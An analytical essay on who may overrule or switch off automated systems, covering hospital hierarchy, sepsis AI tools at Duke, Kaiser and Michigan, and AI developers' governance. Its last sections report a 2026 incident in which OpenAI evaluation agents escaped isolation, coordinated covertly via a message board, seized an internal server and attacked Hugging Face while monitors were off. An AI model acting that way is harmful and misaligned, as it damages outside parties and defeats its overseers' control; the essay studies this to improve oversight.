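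The main record of what the nurses did is a timeline that her husband, Martin Bromiley, compiled after the inquest, although *How mistakes can save lives* (Leslie, 2014) attributes it to Harmer. One nurse arranged an intensive care bed, then cancelled it after seeing how the consultants reacted. Another announced that the kit for opening the windpipe was available, but the consultants ignored her. Campbell reports that the nurses said afterwards that they knew what was supposed to happen but not how to broach the subject.

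These nurses recognised the emergency, and at least two of them acted without waiting for the others, so they weren't bystanders in the sense of the seizure experiment. But they had no right to tell three consultants to change course, and they felt able only to hint.

Diffusion of responsibility may still have affected the consultants. Any of the three could have called for the windpipe to be opened, and *Human Factors in Airway Management* lists unclear roles as well as hierarchy among the lessons of the case. Leslie imagines a consultant who takes comfort from seeing his colleagues struggle with the same tube and doesn't want to look panicky in front of them. This mixture of pluralistic ignorance and embarrassment is plausible, but it is a journalist's reconstruction, and Harmer was unable to interview the surgeon. Most such disasters also have several causes. *Human Factors in Airway Management*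 reports that a national audit of serious airway complications found an average of more than four human-factors failures per case.

Hints have failed in cockpits too. In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled Portland while he tried to find out whether the landing gear was down. As Leslie tells it, the flight engineer warned him that another 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel", but didn't say that they had to land at once. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The landing gear had been down the whole time. Airlines responded by training crews in how to speak and listen to one another. Leslie credits that training with much of the later fall in crashes, though aircraft and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

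### How fear of rank differs from diffusion

*Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* describes the diffusion of responsibility across colleagues, shifts and procedures. The nurses around Elaine Bromiley seem instead to have looked to more senior staff. They thought that somebody had to act immediately, and that the people who could act wouldn't listen.

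In the volunteer's dilemma, acting always works. Suppose instead that a nurse who challenges a consultant has only a probability *r* of changing his mind. If she values the patient's rescue at *b* and avoiding the confrontation at *c*, she gains from speaking only when *rb* > *c*. If *b* is five times *c*, she should speak if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that he will listen. If she has just watched him ignore another nurse, she may put the chance at 10% and so stay silent, even though she is certain that he is wrong and knows that nobody else will speak.

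As with offshore crews, researchers could separate the two causes by varying how many people are present. If rank keeps the nurse quiet, sending the other nurses away won't help, and may make her even less willing to speak because she loses allies. But she is likely to speak more freely to someone of her own grade who makes the same mistake.

The offshore rule that everyone must obey a call to stop raises *r* to nearly 1. A hospital that tells nurses to "speak up" but leaves consultants free to ignore them gives the nurses a duty without the authority to go with it, and *r* stays the same.

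Most training tries to make it easier for junior staff to confront a senior colleague. Friedman, Perelman and colleagues (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, taught some trainee anaesthetists specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave others only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, however, describes attempts to give junior staff scripts for speaking up as largely unsuccessful. It argues that they neglect the leader's responsibility for making it safe to object, and that staff still fear being wrong, starting a conflict or suffering retribution.

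Both findings may be right. A trainee can practise what to say in a simulation, but the supervisor there won't be writing her reference next month. If the lasting obstacle is the consequences of speaking up, consultants need training too. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who later founded a charity on human error in healthcare, told Campbell that he thanks colleagues who remind him of things he was about to do anyway, because one day he might really have forgotten. This habit takes little effort and could raise *r* as well as lower *c*. Virginia Mason went further by having executives answer nurses' alerts and back the nurses against a doctor.

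### Putting a name to the decision

Hospitals commonly put one person in charge of a resuscitation. The leader stands back from the patient if possible, assigns tasks and decides when to try something else. If one of Elaine Bromiley's three consultants had taken this role and left the intubation to the others, he would have had a better chance of noticing how much time had passed. Baumeister and colleagues' experiment with group leaders also supports having a leader. But no trial appears to have compared patients' survival with and without one, and few hospitals would agree to run resuscitations with nobody in charge.

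Harmer suggested a narrower job that doesn't require seniority. In any emergency, one designated person should keep the record and tell the others how much time has passed. A junior nurse can call out "ten minutes" without criticising anyone, because it is her job and everybody expects to hear from her. This removes almost all the difficulty of speaking up, though the consultants could still ignore her. The timekeeper was one of several suggestions at the end of Harmer's review, and he had no data on whether having one saves lives.

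In Britain, the Francis inquiry into poor hospital care in Mid Staffordshire led to a proposal that every hospital patient should have one accountable clinician, so that patients and relatives would know who was in overall charge. The proposal closely fits the Yale case, because Stavert and Lott complained that the question "Who is my doctor?" no longer had a clear answer. An accountable clinician would have to decide which team's advice to follow and when to stop ordering tests, but wouldn't need to know more about rashes than the dermatologists.

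No good study seems to have measured what this did for hospital patients. The nearest evidence comes from general practice, where England gave older patients a named, accountable GP. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, an evaluation by Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, found no effect on the outcomes it measured in the first nine months. Their study plan had listed visits to GPs, referrals to specialists and common tests. The evaluators thought nine months might have been too short.

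The scheme may also have done little to change which doctor patients saw. Many already had a GP they preferred, but in 2013/14, 31% of adults with a preferred GP saw that doctor only some of the time and another 8% almost never did, according to *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*. Naming a GP doesn't make her available for appointments. A hospital consultant who visits the ward every morning is in a stronger position. The GP result therefore suggests that a name alone may achieve little, but it is weak evidence about whether making one clinician accountable works in hospitals.

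Sending results to a named person can also fail, because that person may be overloaded or absent. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* examines delayed diagnoses in the US health system for veterans. One clinician there received more than 100 electronic notifications a day and missed test results. Another, who was covering for a colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. In another case, the system sent biopsy results to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody saw them because the clinic had assigned no one to cover for her. A shared inbox might have been safer in that case, since somebody else could have opened it.

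Alarm settings raise the opposite worry, that staff will use a shared power too freely. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit. A nurse who hears it all night for a patient who is plainly well has good reason to widen the limit or switch the alarm off. She gets immediate quiet, but the risk falls on the patient and on the next shift, who may not know that the alarm is off. If each of 20 staff had an independent 1% chance of silencing an alarm that ought to stay on, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In this calculation, adding people raises the chance of a harmful intervention as well as a helpful one.

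The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires them to decide who may change alarm limits and who may silence alarms. No study appears to have isolated the requirement's effect on patients. Restricting the authority to doctors would make careless changes rarer, but a nurse whose patient has a naturally slow pulse would have to find a doctor before stopping a useless alarm, and in the meantime she might learn to ignore it. A hospital could instead let nurses adjust the limits within a set range, require them to record each change for the next shift, and leave anything beyond that range to a doctor. It could also satisfy the requirement's wording by giving the authority to every nurse and doctor on the ward, which is roughly what the invented hospital did with its sepsis alert.

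## AI tools in use: who may overrule an output and who may switch the tool off

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, an AI tool much like the invented hospital's sepsis alert, in its emergency department. Before the launch, Duke decided which nurse had to look at each warning, whom she had to phone and who could reject the warning.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

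Earlier automatic warnings at Duke had sounded so often that staff grew numb to them, and patients did no better. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the hospital therefore doubted whether frontline staff should receive alerts from its new sepsis tool. The hospital chose the nurses of its rapid response team instead. One nurse carried a tablet that showed the alerts and handed it to a colleague at the end of each 12-hour shift.

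*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a model that estimated every hour each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis. A nurse phoned an emergency doctor about every patient flagged by either system. A patient went on the treatment list only after the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, had independently reviewed the case and agreed.

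The nurse therefore had a duty to respond to each alert, and the doctor had the right to overrule it. She had to tell him about every alert, even one she disbelieved. Duke also kept the duty small enough for one person by setting the threshold so that she would get no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, around 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, or about one phone call every 70 minutes. But she still had patients to see elsewhere in the hospital, so she was less free to respond than a Toyota team leader.

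It took longer to work out whom the nurse should phone. At first she passed messages about treatment to a charge nurse, who ran the department's intake and was supposed to relay them to the bedside nurse. Duke soon had the first nurse call the bedside nurse directly, and it began to use a field in the electronic record that names the doctor covering each patient. These modest changes remove two points at which each person could assume that someone else had passed the message on.

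The first version of Duke's Sepsis Watch had a "snooze" setting that hid a patient from the screen for 12 hours. Duke removed the setting in the second version, in January 2019, and kept every patient visible. Snoozing suppressed whatever the model would have shown about a patient during those hours, so it was closer to switching the system off for one person than to rejecting one output.

Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patients did better. Before the tool's launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. The team planned to compare figures like this from before and after the launch, but it also trained the nurses, sent staff weekly reports and spent roughly 8,000 hours on the project. Any of these efforts could have caused a rise in that percentage.

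Another hospital gave its nurses more discretion. They received alerts from a different sepsis model and decided whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that they passed on about 55% of the alerts, and that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurses may well have picked out the patients who most needed treatment, so the phone calls may not explain the whole difference. This arrangement spares doctors many calls, but Duke's makes it harder for one tired nurse to overlook a septic patient.

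### What Kaiser Permanente's figures can show

Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, put an extra nurse between the software and the ward staff. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care within the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a nurse working remotely reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). The doctor can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. Ward staff never see the score. The remote nurse then checks that the others follow the procedure.

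The rapid response nurses were on duty day and night and had no regular patients of their own, so Kaiser was paying for the free time that the Nigerian response team lacked. Kaiser could spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a single hospital can't do.

After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the program at the other 19 between August 2016 and early 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the program with patients who reached it at hospitals not yet sending alerts.

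| | Program running | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of reaching it | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

The risk of death was 16% lower with the program, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and the trend over time. The estimated difference was 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 stays with an alert. At the threshold Kaiser chose, the model flags only 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate, so ward staff still had to call for help without an alert.

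This is an impressive result for the program, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from giving the alerts to a particular nurse. The hospitals got the software, the remote nurses, the training, and new routines for rescue and palliative care at the same time, and hospitals without the program had no alerts. To isolate the effect of the nurse's role, Kaiser would have needed some hospitals to send the same alerts to everyone on the ward.

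Kaiser's pilot came closest to that. Doctors and nurses at the two pilot hospitals could see the scores on a screen, updated every six hours. Kaiser then switched to hourly scores that only the remote nurses saw, so both the frequency and the audience changed. The main analysis excludes the pilot hospitals because their procedure was different.

There are other reasons for caution. The order was randomized for only three of the 19 hospitals, and the rest joined when the implementation teams could get to them. Escobar and colleagues also found no clinically significant changes in how staff took vital signs or treated patients, so it is unclear what staff did differently to keep more people alive. They could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture was responsible. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credited system integration, new workflows and closer collaboration as well as the software.

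Escobar and colleagues discuss two other studies that had different results. Bedoya and colleagues examined an automated score that frontline nurses largely ignored, and found no change in deaths or admissions to intensive care. This is consistent with nobody taking responsibility for an alert addressed to a whole ward, although the nurses also complained of too many alerts. Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the alerts went to a rapid response team. Patients left hospital sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions again did not change, so having a designated recipient does not guarantee success.

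A larger randomised trial, covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, had a better result. It tested a warning system that uses nurses' notes. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Because units were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than Kaiser's that early warnings can save lives. But since the trial only compared having the system with not having it, it does little to show who should receive the warnings.

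### Staff who could hardly say no

A hospital's AI system flagged a woman for sepsis, and the usual response was a large volume of intravenous fluid. Her nurse, Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

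Hart knew what was wrong and was willing to say so, but he had no recognised right to reject the alert, so his objection looked like disobedience. The woman was spared the fluid because a doctor happened to be within earshot. This is one nurse's account, and the fluid might not have harmed her.

Some hospitals formally require a doctor's approval before a nurse may override an AI alert. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023) describes a cancer nurse in California who was sure that a sepsis alert about her patient was mistaken. She could depart from the protocol only with a doctor's approval, and she risked discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She took the blood sample the protocol called for.

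There is good reason to require a doctor's approval before a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, since the patient can die if the nurse is wrong. But the requirement makes following an alert much easier than questioning it, because a nurse who questions it has to find a doctor and then answer for the result, while one who follows a false alert has done as she was told. It would make sense for the rule to depend on what the alert triggers. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, so a nurse could reasonably be required to take it while she waits for a doctor. Two litres of fluid can do serious harm to a patient with failing kidneys, so a nurse's objection could hold that treatment until a doctor has reviewed it.

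An employer can also let staff overrule an output but make them afraid to do so. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told case managers to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 17 days, that allows about four hours either way. Employees said that case managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth denied using the algorithm to decide what care to cover.

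Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those based on the patients' insurance contracts to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, the case managers could disagree with the algorithm about any one patient but not about many, because each disagreement moved them further from the target.

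To help tell whether staff can overrule a tool in practice, a deployer can record how often they reject its outputs, how often they turn out to be right, and what happens to staff who reject an output wrongly. A very low rejection rate might mean the tool is excellent. But if the rate stays low even on cases where the tool has plainly failed, staff are probably afraid to object or have stopped checking.

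### How Michigan suspended its sepsis model

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its Epic Systems sepsis model in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Nurses noticed the problem and told the hospital that the alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, quoted in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The decision to stop belonged to the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which Singh chaired. He also co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the episode.

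The three to four weeks are counted from the first patient, and none of these accounts gives the date of the first complaint. If nurses began complaining in the second week, they put up with the alerts for a week or more before the committee acted, but if they began in the fourth, it acted within days. We would need that date to judge whether a committee is fast enough to hold override authority.

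Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before first case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
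| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The same rule for triggering a review can fire promptly or too late, depending on what it measures. Over the eight weeks before the first case, the hospitals averaged about 921 alerts a day. Suppose they had agreed to review the model whenever alerts rose 50% above normal. The daily count would have passed that threshold only in the week beginning 28 days after the first case, by which time Michigan had already acted. The share of patients with an alert would have passed it two weeks earlier, because the hospitals were emptying as they cancelled routine operations.

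A trigger at three times the usual volume, like the one suggested earlier for the invented hospital, would not have fired on these figures. It would suit a sudden fault, such as lactate results arriving in the wrong units, but not a gradual rise. Totals for 24 hospitals may also hide a much sharper increase at one of them.

It is not certain that the model had gone wrong. Finlayson and colleagues blame dataset shift, meaning that the patients differed from those in the data used to develop the model. COVID-19 causes fever without the bacterial infection that fever had usually signalled, so on their account many of the alerts were spurious. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that even accurate alerts disrupt care when there are too few staff to respond.

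The committee may have been right to stop the alerts in either case. A nurse who gets more warnings than she can act on gains little from the next one, whether or not it is true. Workload alone can therefore be grounds for stopping a tool. Nurses can judge their workload for themselves, and whoever has the authority to stop the tool doesn't have to prove a fault first. Proof would have taken far longer than four weeks, because someone would have had to establish which flagged patients really had sepsis.

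How the alerts came back is unclear. Wong and colleagues write that the hospital "paused" them, but according to the letter, the committee decommissioned the model. When the study came out in November 2021, Singh described the hospital's alert threshold in the present tense, so the alerts had presumably resumed by then. None of these accounts identifies who had the authority to restart them or what evidence that person would have wanted.

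### Committees and Saturday nights

Under Michigan's arrangement, nurses may recommend a shutdown and a committee may order one, much as workers and the operator may under California's refinery rule. Finlayson and colleagues recommend Michigan's arrangement to other hospitals. In their scheme, doctors and nurses flag anything odd about a model, and a governing committee monitors its accuracy and decides what to do. The committee must make concerns easy to report and must tell the person who reported one that somebody has read it. Virginia Mason's experience supports this last point, because staff there had stopped reporting problems when their reports led to nothing.

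The scheme asks every clinician to flag many kinds of change, including new equipment, new patients and new ways of recording data. Giving everyone this duty invites diffusion of responsibility. Finlayson and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring the committee to watch for the same changes, so the model is still monitored when clinicians report nothing. They also advise that routine IT procedures flag any change to data that a model relies on, which would have dealt with the invented hospital's lactate problem before Saturday night.

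As a further safeguard of this kind, Duke's engineers built a web page that showed daily and weekly averages of all of Sepsis Watch's inputs and outputs. A ninefold jump in average lactate would have been hard to miss there, but only if someone was looking at the page on a Saturday.

A committee is poorly suited to stopping a tool in an emergency because it can take days to convene. That delay may be tolerable when alerts increase gradually over a month, but not when they flood the wards in an hour. A committee is better suited to deciding in advance when the tool must stop and who will stop it at night. At Duke, a committee of senior nurses, doctors and managers approved every change to Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues list its four goals: to promote use of the tool, train staff, report on results and plan for the period after the pilot. Suspending the tool was not one of them. A committee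 whose first goal is to promote a tool may also be slow to switch it off.

Suspending Sepsis Watch would have caused little disruption, because Duke had added it to the emergency department's ordinary care, and the department's own staff still made every diagnosis and gave every treatment. The tool was unavailable for 0.66% of the six-month pilot, or about 29 hours, some of it for planned maintenance. Hospital staff who have worked through such gaps know what a stop involves, so whoever holds the authority to order one has less to fear from using it.

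National guidance has moved in the same direction as Finlayson and colleagues. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements include a governance structure, continuing checks on quality and confidential reporting of safety problems. None specifically covers who may suspend a tool, although a hospital could decide this as part of its governance. Wong and colleagues were more direct in 2021, writing that hospitals using AI have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable its alerts rapidly.

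### What a second checker adds

Organisations that don't trust one person to catch a machine's errors often add a second. If each independently catches 84% of the errors, together they miss 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6%. But each may relax because the other is there. If both fall to 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, the same share that one attentive person would miss alone.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who did the job alone. She concluded that two people do not necessarily notice more than one. This is diffusion of responsibility, and it occurred without an emergency, an audience or a frightening boss, in a task that only required people to keep checking.

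In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects on circuit boards, half of them alone and half with a robot as a partner. The robot had already inspected and marked the second group's boards. It was reliable but missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who followed the robot.

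The people who worked with the robot inspected almost the whole of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that these people paid less attention to what they were looking at. An employer would find this hard to detect, because a log of time spent or area covered would look normal. Telling people to take longer would probably not help.

The lapse in attention does let more defects through, but the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the robot finds 90 of every 100 defects and a person catches 66% of the remaining ten, the rate in the experiment. Together they find about 97. A person alone, at 84%, would find 84, and a robot followed by a fully attentive person would find about 98. The robot and the person therefore still find more together than the person would alone, and the lapse means they miss between one and two more defects in 100.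 It matters most when the few errors that a machine misses are the dangerous ones, as they may be with sepsis.

The people in both experiments looked for errors, but an organisation also has to decide what two people must do once they find one. Suppose two nurses would each recognise a faulty sepsis alert on 84% of nights and wrongly suspend a sound one on 5%.

| | Faulty alert suspended | Sound alert suspended |
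|---|---|---|
| One nurse decides | 84% | 5% |
| Either nurse may suspend it | 97% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 71% | 0.25% |

The figures hold only if the nurses judge independently and neither becomes less careful because the other is also checking. Requiring agreement makes sense when the action is the main danger, as when EU law requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. It works badly for stopping a faulty tool, because each additional approval required is another chance for the stop to fail.

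Something similar happens when an alert passes through a chain of people. In Kaiser's program, the remote nurse, the rapid response nurse or the doctor could fail to pass on or act on an alert. If each of them wrongly dropped 5% of the true alerts they received, about 14% would never lead to treatment. Kaiser limited this by having the remote nurse follow up with the others. It also gave each person a different task. The remote nurse read the record, the rapid response nurse examined the patient and the doctor decided on treatment, so none of them could assume that someone else was doing the same job.

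People who oversee AI seem to want this kind of clarity. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. When they discussed what would have helped, they named four needs, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The workshops did not test whether a clearer role would have led them to catch more errors. But an overseer with so little time has to leave something unchecked, and she can choose sensibly what to skip only if she knows which errors she is responsible for catching.

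## AI developers: who can halt a training run or withdraw a model

A hospital can suspend an AI tool on its own wards, but only the developer can withdraw the underlying model from every customer or stop training its successor. Developers also run models that no customer sees. A training run is the long computation that produces or improves a model, and an evaluation tests what the model can do. During either one, the model may act as an agent, running code and using tools, so it can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

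A developer may need to delay something that hasn't started, such as a release, or halt something already running, such as an agent attacking another company's servers. There are usually weeks to argue about a delay, but whoever is on call may have to halt a running system within minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they make large decisions about risk, but it is harder to tell who must halt a running model.

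### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it should go ahead.

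The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic (2026). The policy's governance section does not expressly let either body reverse a release. A board can usually replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one model.

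The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This argument is convenient for a company in a race, so there is good reason to take the decision away from the executives. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people this rule restrains, makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy and so would probably decide whether the rule applies.

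The policy's procedures don't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If a release needs approval from both, either can block it, which makes releases more cautious. If halting a running model also needed approval from both, halts would become less reliable, as with the two nurses who had to agree before suspending the sepsis alert. The officer may also find it hard to object, because the chief executive runs the company.

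Other employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. The company also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. The right to report breaches resembles a California refinery worker's right to recommend a shutdown, but it is narrower, because a model can become dangerous without anybody breaching the policy.

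The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". That might cover withdrawing a model, but the governance section gives nobody an express duty to halt one that is already running. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users after a government order. Its chief executive presumably had the authority to do this, but the policy doesn't identify who must act if a model goes wrong outside working hours.

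### A duty to pause and a freedom to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy is less strict, but it still requires a delay in development and deployment if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay must last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

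In other circumstances Anthropic may pause but, like the hospital's 20 staff, doesn't have to. The policy does commit it to "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 the company added a sentence stating explicitly that it is free to pause.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a harder problem than the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough, because a developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may still leave most of the danger in place.

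The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from an agent that the company itself is running, because halting that agent removes the danger it poses, whatever competitors do. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to promise a unilateral pause in development while still requiring a named person to halt any of its own agents that attack somebody.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from across the company. It assesses the most advanced models and their safeguards, oversees the Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks from such models) and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. This account comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on how its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models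 and datasets.

The description doesn't specify which leader decides or what the committee may do if it disagrees. In the same report, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which a model misbehaves, including who may pause the activity, isolate systems and approve their return, so staff were presumably unclear about those rights in July.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release review, however strict, would not have stopped it.

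### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them nevertheless communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

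The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
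| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was working | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder's access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
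| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken | It informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

OpenAI is almost the only source for what its staff knew and decided. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but the agreed scope of their review excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues can largely confirm what the agents did, but not why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

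### Why OpenAI did not stop the agents sooner

The on-call staff on 27 June had the best early opportunity to intervene. They responded to an alert, traced it to an evaluation and found that agents were using the server to communicate, but then advised against a stop. Diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation for what happened that day, because the staff investigated the problem and reached a conclusion rather than waiting for one another to act.

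OpenAI doesn't report their reasoning. They may have thought the agents could do little harm from inside the test environment. As with the sepsis alert, stopping would be justified above a 50% chance of a real problem if missing one did the same harm as a needless stop, but above about 2% if it did 50 times as much. The same evidence could justify stopping or continuing, depending on how far they trusted the barriers around the agents.

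With a trigger fixed in advance, they would not have had to make that estimate. OpenAI is now drafting triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. The findings of 27 June seem to include both.

Information was also lost between the two responses. Responders knew about the message board by 27 June, but eight days later the leaders who handled the outage didn't, and they didn't appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. Their staff repaired the security flaw they had found, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the board. The agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new board the same day.

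OpenAI describes the 7 July restart without naming anyone who approved it. Responders had fixed the server but had not found out why the agents attacked it. A restart rule like the US offshore one would have given someone at OpenAI a reason to ask what the agents might try next, though that person could still have been wrong.

The observation in late May is the hardest to interpret. The team may have thought the behaviour was harmless, reported it to someone who did nothing, or assumed that the security staff already knew. Only the last would be diffusion of responsibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on, which is consistent with all three explanations. The team's messages from that week might show which is correct, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

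Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day and conceded slightly more in one than in the other. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in the shorter public account that they "should have".

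### Why Hugging Face stopped the attack first

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarises Hugging Face's report. The company didn't know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even without that information, an intruder on its own servers was reason enough to act, and nobody disputed its right to lock the intruder out.

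Misbehavior was harder for OpenAI's staff to recognize because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an agent breaking into something may look as though it is doing the assigned task. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but they weren't running on the evaluations involved.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is believable, because some agents wrote that they were going too far, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the test probably overstates how well they would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

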